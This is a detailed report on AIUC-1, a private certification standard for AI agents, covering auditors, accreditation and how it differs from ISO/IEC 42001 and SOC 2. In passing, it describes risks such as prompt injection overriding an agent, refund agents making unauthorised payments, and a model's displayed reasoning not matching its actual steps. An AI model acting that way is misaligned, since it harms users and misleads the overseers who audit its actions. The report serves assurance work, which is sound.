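# Third-party certification of AI agents: AIUC-1, auditor accreditation and the difference from model evaluation

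## What AIUC-1 is and who does what in a certification scheme

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. It sets requirements in six areas (security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society), and a company whose agent meets them can obtain a certificate to show its customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched the standard in July 2025. An AI agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software, and it can take actions for a user or a company. Those actions worry buyers because they create risks beyond the misleading answers a chatbot can give. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can make a wrong payment.

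### A refund agent with a certificate

Suppose an online retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent that can look up orders, answer customers in chat and issue refunds without asking an employee first. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which sells such agents, lists the main risks. The agent might invent a refund policy, change an account without authorisation or show one customer another customer's data. It might also follow a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a message or document to override the agent's instructions. The seller responds to the retailer's concerns about these risks by presenting an AIUC-1 certificate.

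The seller hands over the certificate, but it is AIUC that certifies that a particular agent met a particular version of AIUC-1 when AIUC and an outside audit firm examined it. The audit firm collected evidence about the seller's policies and safeguards and wrote a report, and AIUC ran the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios. The retailer can ask for the report, which includes the test results, and Fin advises buyers to do so, since a badge on a website doesn't show those details. Fin also describes the certificate as "an assurance mechanism, not a blanket guarantee". That is true of any certificate, and it matters for software whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

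Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools, data flows and operating environment. If the certified version could look up orders but had no refund tool, the retailer learns almost nothing about refunds from the certification.

### The roles

Certification involves several jobs, and schemes differ in which organisation does each. The standard owner writes and revises the standard and sets the rules for certifying against it. The applicant is the company that asks for certification, which in the refund case is the seller. The applicant need not have built the underlying technology. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear's article for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, gives the example of Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site that built a voice agent on ElevenLabs'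 platform and then obtained a certificate for it. The retailer could do the same later if it customised the refund agent heavily and wanted to reassure its own business partners.

The auditor is the outside firm that gathers evidence, judges it against the standard and writes the audit report. The certification body decides whether a defined agent or organisation meets the standard at a stated time (the certification decision) and issues the certificate. The buyer relies on the result, usually without having watched any of the work.

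The accrediting body examines firms, not agents. It recognises a firm as competent and impartial enough to audit or certify against a named standard. A typical example is UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for the American audit firm Schellman. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, recognises Schellman under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international rules for bodies that certify management systems, and lists ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, as one Schellman may certify against.

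The table compares AIUC-1 with the two schemes that buyers most often discuss alongside it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls.

| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard owner | AIUC | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that publish it jointly | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) |
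| Applicant | A company that builds or deploys an agent | Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI | A service company, such as a cloud software vendor |
| Auditor | An outside firm with AIUC's accreditation, such as Schellman or Coalfire | Auditors working for the certification body | An independent accounting firm |
| Certification body | AIUC | A firm with accreditation for the standard, such as Schellman or BSI | None; the accountant signs an attestation |
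| Accrediting body | AIUC | National bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom | None; the AICPA runs a peer review of accounting firms |
| Technical testing of the agent | AIUC | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme |
| Buyer | A company that wants to use the agent | The organisation's customers and partners | The service company's customers |

AIUC holds four of the roles listed in its column of the table. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations hold the corresponding roles. ISO and IEC publish the standard and leave certifying to others, and a national body decides which firms may certify. AIUC also sells insurance on agents it certifies, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

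### How AIUC and the auditor divide the work

On 3 February 2026, Schellman announced that it was the first authorised auditor of AIUC-1. According to its press release (Schellman, 2026), AIUC "conducts technical evaluations and issues certification", while Schellman collects the audit evidence, writes the detailed report and provides what the release calls certification guidance.

AIUC's involvement starts well before the tests. In Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an account from April, the process runs as follows once the parties have agreed which agents to assess:

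1. AIUC's team works through the applicant's policies, technical documents and safeguards and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC's team helps the applicant close those gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent against adversarial scenarios.
4. The auditor evaluates the evidence independently and determines whether it conforms to the standard.

So AIUC would first act as something close to an adviser to the seller of the refund agent, then as an examiner. The auditor's full audit would come only at the end.

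Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue a certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor evaluates the evidence and makes that decision. Fin states that only AIUC can issue a certificate, which matches the February release. The release deserves more weight because it quotes AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman is a party to the arrangement. Most likely, the auditor determines whether the agent conforms to the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate based on that finding and its own test results. None of these accounts establishes whether AIUC could refuse a certificate to an agent the auditor found compliant, or grant one over the auditor's objection.

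Other firms have joined since February. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation from AIUC, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors already in the scheme. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also takes part. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a narrow role for the company, an "Operational Controls Audit" of the applicant's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

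The same firm can therefore have different powers under different schemes. Schellman was the first firm that ANAB, the American accreditation board, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The work took eight months, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. Under that accreditation, Schellman audits an organisation and issues the certificate itself. As an accounting firm, it also signs SOC 2 reports. Under AIUC-1, it reports its findings and AIUC issues the certificate.

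The word "accredited" can therefore mislead the retailer. BSI lists its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA, among the reasons to choose it for AIUC certification. These are evidence that BSI knows how to run an audit of AI governance, but they don't cover AIUC-1, for which the accreditation comes from AIUC.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs the AI it builds or uses. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* identifies the management system as the object of the assessment. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, the standard is for any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI products or services. An auditor assessing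 the seller of the refund agent would ask who is responsible for AI risk, how the company assesses a new product and what management does with the findings. The auditor might well ask for records of the seller's tests on the agent, but would read them as evidence that the seller's process works. A company can follow a sound process and still ship an agent that pays out on a forged receipt. Sensiba, which is accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, acknowledges that the standard does not measure whether one agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they do not.

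SOC 2 covers a service company's controls, chiefly those that protect its customers' data. The AICPA governs the scheme, and an independent accounting firm examines the company and signs an attestation, which is an opinion on the controls and not a certificate. The opinion covers either a single date or, in SOC 2 Type II, a period of time. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard* describes Type II as testing whether security controls operated effectively over the review period. At the refund agent's seller, the accountant might check who can open the order database, whether former employees have lost their access, and whether somebody approved each software change. A customer could still talk the agent into paying a refund that the policy forbids, even if all of these controls worked, because the agent would be using valid credentials, on an approved version of the software, to do something its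 permissions allow. Zeltser places such agent-specific risks outside the scope of SOC 2.

These contrasts hold because each scheme assesses something different, though much of the commentary that draws them comes from firms that sell two or three of the services and gain if buyers conclude that each scheme covers something the others miss. AIUC-1 is less purely a test of behaviour than its promoters suggest. Zeltser warns that some controls in the safety and society areas call for judgement and can be met with documents alone, so buyers should look at which tests support them. He also advises buyers to check whether the vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001, because evidence about an agent doesn't show how well the company is run.

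### Where AIUC and its standard came from

AIUC announced itself on 23 July 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that its three founders came from AI companies, AI testing and insurance. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, had been the first product and go-to-market hire at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani had led insurance work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, then served as chief operating officer of METR, a research non-profit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which had given young software companies a way to show large customers that they could be trusted. He also compared it to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather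 than by manufacturers such as Toyota.

AIUC's plan at launch combined standards, audits and insurance. As AIUC described them to Insurance Journal, the audits were its own tests of agents against its standard. Schellman was announced as the first authorised outside auditor a little over six months after launch, so the division of labour in the table is newer than the standard.

AIUC started with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, through his fund NFDG. Goldman names the investment firms Emergence and Terrain, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB among the other investors. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, an interview with Kvist, also lists Cosmos Ventures as a backer.

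AIUC's funding after its seed round is less well documented. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, wrote on 22 September 2026 that AIUC "has raised $40 million", citing an interview with Kvist on the technology podcast Latent Space. That could mean one round or the total so far. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, in *AIUC-1*, gives separate figures of about €34 million for the latest round and about €47 million in total. Those amounts are in almost the same ratio as $40 million and $55 million, and a $40 million round plus the seed money would total $55 million. The figures are therefore consistent with a second round of about $40 million. Both reports are second-hand and neither names the investors, so the amount is best treated as reported but unconfirmed.

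AIUC-1 is a private standard that no legislature has enacted and no international standards body has adopted. The law does not require sellers to have it, and holding it does not show compliance with any law, even though AIUC drew on the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the American federal standards agency, when it wrote the requirements. Buyers routinely ask for SOC 2 even though it is also private, but SOC 2 has been in use for years and belongs to the AICPA, the professional association of the accountants who sign the reports. According to Zeltser, AIUC calls AIUC-1 a standard on its own authority.

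In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public registry of cloud and AI providers' security controls, announced that companies in the registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. This will make certified agents easier for a retailer to find. The Alliance is recognising a standard that it helped to write as one of AIUC-1's technical contributors.

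## Writing a standard that an auditor can check

An auditor cannot directly check whether an agent is safe, but she can check, for example, that a refund limit exists and that a log shows it stopping a payment. To arrive at checks like these, AIUC-1 starts with a risk and sets a requirement that states what the seller must achieve. Each requirement has controls, which are specific measures that an auditor can check, and the seller supplies evidence for each control.

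AIUC published the current text of AIUC-1, its third-quarter release, on 15 July 2026. The release added two requirements with coding agents in mind, A008 on leaked credentials and B010 on insecure patterns in the code an agent writes. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulators), includes the release's requirements and controls as an annex.

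### From a risk to a piece of evidence

A coding agent writes software from a description in ordinary language, so somebody at the online retailer could use one to build a returns page without knowing how to program. *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), which the coding-agent company Lovable wrote with AIUC, explains why coding agents need their own rules. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while a coding agent produces source code, database designs and running applications that handle real users' data. If the team has no developers, a flaw can go live before anyone qualified has checked the software.

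Such flaws are common. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading models on 200 coding tasks, in which the models produced working code far more often than secure code. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. The study tested models, and a finished product with its own safeguards might do better. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) for patterns that often point to a security weakness. They argue that agents introduce risks in high-impact files too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

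Unsafe dependencies are one such risk. Most software relies on packages of other people's code, which it downloads from public registries according to a list called a manifest. An agent may list a package that doesn't exist, because the model made up a plausible name. An attacker who notices can register the name and publish malicious code under it. The agent may also pick a malicious lookalike of a popular package, or ask for the "latest" version of a real one, so that the next build downloads whatever the package's owner, or someone who stole the owner's password, published most recently.

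Requirement B010 covers this risk: "Implement safeguards to promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code." An auditor could do little with that sentence alone, but under it AIUC lists three measures that a seller should take and three more that it may take. The first three concern common web vulnerabilities, login and access code, and dependencies. AIUC's examples for the dependency control, B010.3, include avoiding wildcard version numbers, verifying that a suggested package exists in its registry before writing it into the code, and avoiding packages known to be abandoned or to imitate others.

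An auditor could request the instruction or setting that bans wildcard versions, and the code that looks up each package name. These would show that the safeguard exists. To check that it works, she could ask for a log entry of the lookup rejecting an invented name, and for the manifests of some recently generated projects. A policy document stating that the company takes supply-chain security seriously would not be enough.

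B010.3 also shows how a seller can satisfy a control without removing all of the risk. Looking up a package name catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it, after which the lookup succeeds. A seller would need a further check, such as the package's age or number of users, but AIUC's examples don't mention one.

A008 addresses a simpler accident. A user pastes an API key, a password that one program uses to reach another, into the chat. The agent copies the key into a source file, the user publishes the file, and strangers can use the service at the user's expense. AIUC lists three "shoulds": detect credentials in what users type, keep secrets out of generated code, and safely store the credentials that users provide for connecting the agent to other services. To keep secrets out of generated code, a seller might instruct the model to refer to a secret-management tool instead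 of the key itself, then scan the generated files for anything that looks like a key.

However, the requirement and its controls don't quite match. A008 requires sellers to prevent leaks in inputs, outputs, logs and credential storage, but the controls say only that sellers "may" remove secrets from logs and conversation history. A seller could leave keys in its logs without violating the controls, but the requirement would give an auditor grounds to object. The auditor would have to decide which to follow.

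For a refund agent, AIUC starts with the risk of an unauthorised refund or a call to the wrong payment tool. The evidence of safeguards is the settings that authorise tools (D003.1), limits on rates or transactions (D003.2) and records of tool calls (D003.3). An outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data (D004.1). AIUC-1 has no matching requirement for third-party testing of the security of generated code (B010), but if a seller lists insecure code among its own risks, that risk falls under C012, the requirement to test "customer-defined" risks.

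### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC sorts the requirements into six domains and gives each domain a letter. The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements.

| Domain | Active requirements, July 2026 | Requirements for third-party testing of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | None |
| B. Security | 10 | B001, resistance to adversarial attack |
| C. Safety | 12 | C010 to C012, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs and customer-defined risks |
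| D. Reliability | 4 | D002 and D004, hallucinations and tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | None |
| F. Society | 2 | None |

Published counts disagree mainly because AIUC keeps changing the list. The numbering runs to 53, but in the first quarter of 2026 AIUC merged two requirements, E007 and E014, into others and kept their numbers in the list, marked "retired". LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items for the January 2026 version, which is correct for the list after those mergers and before A008 and B010 were added. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide, already showed 51 in March. It probably included the two retired numbers, in which case its list differs from the July list, which also has 51.

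Controls are harder to count. One account of the July version gives 130, half of them mandatory, while the annex has roughly 120 "shoulds" and 65 "mays", or about 185 in total. Both totals may describe the same text, because AIUC seems to group some of these statements under a single number. For example, the three "shoulds" on testing tool calls share the number D004.1.

Some whole requirements in AIUC-1 are optional for the seller, including C007 (flagging high-risk outputs for human review), C009 (letting users pause or stop the system) and E013 (a quality management system). Within a requirement that does apply, AIUC treats controls worded with "may" as supplemental, so these are optional too. In the refund example, human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a certified refund agent need not have it. AIUC puts its core controls under "should", which may mislead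 readers used to ISO documents, where "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation.

Some rules apply only to agents with a particular capability. The rules on generated code matter for a coding agent but hardly at all for one that answers customers by telephone. E016, by contrast, includes an audio notice at the start of a voice call. AIUC's scoping guidance determines which requirements apply to each agent, so a given certificate may cover fewer than the standard's 51 requirements.

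### Documents, safeguards and results

Some AIUC-1 requirements call for a document, others for a working safeguard or a measured result. E001 requires a plan for security breaches with a named person in charge. B010 and A008 require safeguards. D004 requires an outside party to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. When Lovable (2026) announced its certificate on 22 July, it described four kinds of evidence: documented policies, technical implementation, operational process and quarterly attack tests by a third party.

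Documents are easy to produce and check, and for some risks they are the right evidence to require. If an agent leaks data, for example, the company should already have written down who will call the customers. But a company can write a good plan and never rehearse it. Of the standard's domains, the one on society relies most on documents. F002 covers catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and its only "should" is to supply the foundation-model developer's own test results. This is sensible because a small company selling a refund agent cannot run such tests, but it means the evidence comes from outside the agent under audit.

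A working safeguard is better evidence than a policy, because an auditor can inspect its configuration and watch it operate. A standard that requires a working safeguard also leaves the seller free to choose the technique. However, a filter may be in place and still miss most of what it should catch.

Measured results come closest to what the retailer wants to know, but they are the hardest to write into a standard because somebody has to choose the test, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate. AIUC-1's testing requirements cover who tests, how often, and what the seller must record and repair, but the July text contains no general pass mark for the results. B010 could in principle require a measured result, since the study that Lagonsin reported used two established benchmarks for the security of generated code. The drawback is that sellers would tune their agents to the benchmark.

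In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends relying on logs of what an agent did, such as tool calls, permissions used and human approvals, and treating a model's account of its own reasoning as an unverified explanation. The reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, so an auditor who relied on it could approve a decision process the model didn't follow.

The drafters also had to choose between precise rules and general aims. AIUC mostly states a general aim and then gives examples. These give an auditor an idea of what AIUC wants without binding a seller to a technique that may be obsolete in a year. But auditors may disagree about whether some other technique is good enough. Under C001, for instance, a seller should align its list of risks "with external frameworks and standards", and almost any list could pass.

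Precise text has problems too, because it goes out of date and its errors matter more. B001 suggests classifying attacks by NIST's 2023 taxonomy, although NIST issued a newer edition in March 2025, which AIUC cites in the same submission. E004 lists the changes to an agent that need formal approval, but in the annex the list ends with "other changes that drive material", and the noun after "material" is missing. An auditor can guess the intention from the example that follows, a 10% shift in performance on evaluations, but she would be guessing about the rule's only numerical trigger.

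### Revising every quarter

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Besides the two mergers, the first-quarter update of 2026 modified 26 requirements and labelled evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party, according to the wiki page *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard*. According to the same page, the second-quarter update focused on agent permissions, third-party risk and the security of MCP, the Model Context Protocol, through which many agents connect to outside tools. AIUC added the rules for coding agents in July and has scheduled the next release for 15 October.

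The reason for this pace is that the risks change quickly, according to the notes to the podcast episode *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, which features speakers from AIUC and Schellman. The coding rules support this. Lovable and AIUC described the extension to coding agents on 13 May, AIUC released the rules on 15 July, and Lovable announced its certificate a week later. By late August, the coding tool Cursor also listed AIUC-1 among its certifications, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. If the standard were updated only every five years, buyers of these products would have had nothing specific to ask for.

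Fast revision makes the standard harder to use. Auditors must learn the new rules, and sellers must gather new evidence, sometimes for a product that has not changed. Outsiders have only weeks to find mistakes like the one in E004. A buyer comparing two certificates also needs to know which release of the standard each one used, because an agent certified in the spring was not checked against A008 or B010. What happens to such certificates afterwards depends on AIUC's rules for keeping them valid.

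AIUC could make quarterly releases less disruptive by publishing only small corrections and new examples every three months and adding new obligations once a year. This would keep most of the benefit of quarterly releases, except when a new kind of product arrives, as coding agents did.

### Who contributes and who decides

AIUC takes advice from a consortium of security executives, technical contributors and peer reviewers. The executives work for the kind of company that buys agents, so they know what a procurement department will ask. Lovable names Stanford, MIT, MITRE (an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government) and the Cloud Security Alliance among those who gave input. *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (Gustafsson, 2026) also lists the law firm Orrick. Giving input does not imply endorsement, and "Stanford" may mean one professor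 who commented on a draft.

AIUC has the final say on the standard. It keeps the authoritative registry of requirements and evidence and publishes each release. Contributors can influence its decisions but cannot overrule them. Some contributors also have a stake in the outcome. Lovable, for example, helped present the coding rules and then obtained a certificate.

ISO develops standards by consensus among national bodies. For ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023, a joint committee of ISO and IEC prepared the drafts. Its members are national standards organisations, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, which send experts to working groups. After the committee settles a draft, the national bodies have twelve weeks to comment and vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes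 are against. The committee must answer the comments, and a second vote follows if the text changes in substance. Members review the published standard at least every five years.

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. ISO does not require unanimity, but a national body that thinks a clause is wrong can vote against it and force the committee to respond. Somebody who objects to B010 can write to AIUC, which may or may not act on the comment.

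The ISO procedure does not guarantee balance. Taking part requires time and travel, which is easier for large companies than for consumer groups, and a text that dozens of countries must accept tends towards general language. The procedure is also slow. The twelve-week vote alone would have taken longer than the nine weeks between Lovable and AIUC's joint paper in May and the July release. The delay hardly matters for a management system, which changes slowly, but it matters a lot for rules about which packages a coding agent may install. Private drafting suits those rules better, provided buyers remember that one company can rewrite them.

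### What a mapping shows

AIUC publishes mappings, also called crosswalks, between its requirements and other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. A mapping is a table that pairs an item in one document with items on the same subject in another. A company that already reviews who has access to its systems for an ISO audit can see that B007 requires something similar and reuse the records. Drata (2026), a maker of compliance software, added support for AIUC-1 to its product and worked with AIUC to match its own controls and ready-made policy templates to the six domains. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, presents AIUC-1 as a layer on top of the frameworks a company already follows.

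Two documents can cover the same subject but demand different things. For example, AIUC's mapping to the Financial Stability Board's recommended practices, a mapping AIUC calls illustrative, shows human oversight as covered. That row lists the optional requirements C007 and C009 where a seller has chosen them, some supplemental workflows for human review, human approval for sensitive tools, and detailed execution records. Human approval is also supplemental, and the execution records seem to be optional too, corresponding to a "may" in the standard. An agent could therefore apparently hold an AIUC-1 certificate with none of the items in that row in place.

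The same gap exists with the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them, and to run a quality management system. The nearest equivalents in AIUC-1, C009 and E013, are both optional. Under European law, a system that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. AIUC-1 is not a harmonised standard, and mapping it to the Act cannot make it one.

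E008 calls for quarterly internal reviews of decisions about the AI system, so it maps naturally to the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on internal audit and management review. But those clauses cover more than one agent, and a seller could review its refund agent every quarter while neglecting the other AI it builds. NIST's framework is voluntary and has no certificate, so a mapping to it can't prove formal compliance.

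One requirement in AIUC-1, E012, addresses the law directly. A seller must identify the AI laws and standards that apply to it, document how it intends to comply, and review that record every six months. The auditor checks that the seller has done this work, while regulators and courts decide whether the seller complies with those laws.

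## How auditors are accredited

AIUC-1 leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement, and the retailer can't check the auditor's work because it never sees the seller's code or settings. It has to rely on someone else to check that the auditor's firm knows how to audit an agent and has no reason to be lenient with the seller.

Different bodies check the auditors under each scheme, and one product can involve several schemes. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that its agents had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate. The company already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. Under the ISO rules, an accreditation body checks the firm that issues the certificate. State licensing boards and other accountants check the firm that signs a SOC 2 report. AIUC checks the AIUC-1 auditors itself.

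### Accreditation under the ISO rules

Sauce Labs (2026), a software-testing company, announced in June that NQA, a certification body, had audited it and awarded it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under accreditation from UKAS. If UKAS found that NQA had issued certificates carelessly, NQA could lose its accreditation.

Accreditation bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17011, which bars them from certifying companies themselves or advising the firms they accredit. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate each one's compliance by visiting its offices, reading its files and accompanying its assessors on visits. Their international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, started work on 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certification, and ILAC, its counterpart for laboratories. Many certificates and guides still carry the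 IAF's name. Members that pass the evaluation recognise each other's accreditations, so a retailer in Chicago can treat a certificate issued under UKAS's accreditation like one issued under ANAB's.

Accreditation bodies differ in legal status. The British government appointed UKAS as the country's only national accreditation body, while ANAB is a private non-profit that competes with other American accreditation bodies. A firm can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

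An accreditation body assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for certifying management systems. A certification body must show that its auditors are competent and that it controls conflicts of interest. For example, whoever decides on a certificate must not have carried out the audit, and a certification body that advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that company.

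ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems. It requires the audit team to have knowledge of AI, because an auditor experienced in checking password policies may not know how to judge a company's assessment of what its AI could do to customers. It also sets rules for calculating the length of an audit, since a firm could otherwise undercut its competitors by sending one person for a day.

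ANAB accredited Schellman, its first firm for ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so it must have relied on ISO/IEC 17021-1 together with interim rules or a draft. According to Sensiba, ANAB granted the first accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. Accreditation bodies normally give firms a deadline for moving to a new standard. A buyer can check whether a firm's current schedule of accreditation mentions ISO/IEC 42006.

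### What the assessors look at

Suppose a firm that already certifies information security wants to certify AI management systems too. It applies to ANAB and sends its procedures, its auditors' qualifications and its analysis of possible conflicts of interest. Assessors then visit the firm's office to interview the people who assign auditors, make certification decisions and handle complaints, and they compare the answers with the written procedures. They might find, for example, that the salesperson who brought in a client also decides how many days the audit will take.

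The assessors also review the files of completed audits, from the contract to the certificate. They might check whether the lead auditor had the required knowledge of AI, whether the client corrected each nonconformity, and whether someone outside the audit team made the certification decision. They can find missing work this way, but they can't tell whether the auditor asked good questions, because the auditor wrote the file.

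In a witness audit, an assessor accompanies the firm's auditors to a real client and observes without helping. The client might say that it assesses the risks of every new AI product before launch. A good auditor would choose a recent product herself and ask to see its assessment, while a weak one would accept whichever example the client offered. Both could write "risk assessments reviewed" in the file, so the assessor has to watch them work to see the difference.

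The firm must correct the problems the assessors find. People at the accreditation body who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the firm, and for which standards. ISO/IEC 17011 requires a full reassessment at least every five years and normally allows no more than two years between visits. Many accreditation bodies visit every year and witness further audits in between. If a firm's work gets worse, the accreditation body can suspend, narrow or withdraw its accreditation. The firm can appeal, and nobody who made the decision may hear the appeal.

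The process is thorough, but the accreditation body sees only a sample of a firm's work. The firm knows about a witness audit in advance and can send its best people. The firm also pays the accreditation body's fees, and in the United States it could switch to another body. Peer evaluation limits how lenient an accreditation body can become, though the evaluators also work from samples.

### Why product certification is the closer model

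ISO/IEC 17021-1 is an awkward fit for AIUC-1 because it was made for certifying how an organisation runs itself, while AIUC certifies a particular agent. The corresponding international standard for certifying an agent is ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certification body to define exactly which product it is certifying and to evaluate that product against stated requirements. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must then decide whether to certify the product. The evaluation may combine laboratory tests, inspections and an audit of the manufacturer's management system, and each part must meet the relevant requirements of the standard for that kind of work. The standard for testing is ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose and that it understands how uncertain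 its results are. AIUC-1 similarly combines an audit of documents and safeguards with tests of the product.

If AIUC applied for accreditation under this model, ANAB or a similar body would visit its office, read its certification files and watch its testers at work. Schellman would count as an outside firm doing part of the evaluation for AIUC, and AIUC would be responsible for the quality of that part. AIUC would therefore still check its auditors, but the accreditation body would assess how well it did so.

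The owner of a private standard can also leave certification to others, as happens with GLOBALG.A.P., a private farm standard that many supermarkets require. Its owner writes the standard, and certification bodies accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 inspect the farms and issue the certificates. An accreditation body, not the owner, regularly assesses the certification bodies. So AIUC-1's private status doesn't explain why AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

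A young company might put off accreditation for practical reasons. An accreditation body would need assessors who understand attacks on agents and can keep up with a standard that changes every quarter. ISO/IEC 17065 also bars a certification body from providing consultancy to its clients, so AIUC would have to limit its help with closing gaps before an audit to explaining the requirements.

### Licences and peer review for SOC 2

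An accounting firm needs a licence, not accreditation, to sign a SOC 2 report. American states license certified public accountants (CPAs), who must pass an examination and gain work experience, and generally require their firms to have a permit too. *A new frontier*, an article about accountants as evaluators of AI systems in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, presents this licensing as a safeguard of their objectivity and independence. The AICPA has an interest in that conclusion, but an accountant does risk more than one line of business, because if a state board takes away her licence, she can't sign audits of financial statements either.

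The accountant must follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which require her to be independent of the client, have a competent team and gather enough evidence for her opinion. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA's ethics committee has clarified the independence rules for this kind of work, effective 15 June 2026.

The AICPA's peer review programme checks whether firms follow the standards. Every three years, an accountant from another firm examines the firm's quality management system and a selection of its reports. If the firm signs SOC 2 reports, the reviewer must select at least one SOC engagement. The reviewer reads the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the opinion, then rates the firm pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. A separate committee must accept the review. A firm with a poor rating must take corrective action, such as training its staff or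 having an outsider read its reports before it issues them.

A firm that refuses to cooperate or keeps failing can be removed from the peer review programme. Most state boards require firms that do this work to undergo peer review, so removal would put the firm's permit at risk. Only the state board can take away a licence. The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria and runs the peer reviews, so it too is both standard owner and supervisor. But it doesn't examine the companies, and the boards get their powers from state law.

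These powers haven't kept poor work out of the market. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* describes how technology vendors have made SOC reporting more efficient but have also brought promises of "fast and easy" reports. *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, in the same journal, reports that accountants are signing large numbers of reports, often within days or weeks. It warns that an accountant who agrees to an unrealistic deadline in return for referrals could put her independence in doubt, and it quotes advice to report firms that break the standards to the state board. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has since given reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy. Because reviews happen every three years, a firm with bad habits may sign hundreds of reports before a review catches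 it.

Peer review also doesn't show whether an accountant can audit an AI agent. The attestation standards allow her to bring in specialists for subjects she doesn't know well enough, and a SOC 2 examination of the company selling the refund agent may not require any knowledge of prompt injection. But an AIUC-1 auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba.

### How AIUC accredits its auditors

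Sensiba's is the best-documented case of accreditation by AIUC, because the firm went through two stages in public.

In the summer of 2026, Sensiba announced that it had provisional accreditation. It said this meant that a witness audit was under way and that full accreditation would follow once it had completed the audit to AIUC's standards. In the witness audit, AIUC observed Sensiba as it audited Cresta, a company that sells AI agents for customer-service centres. On 4 November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited assessor and described AIUC as the accrediting body.

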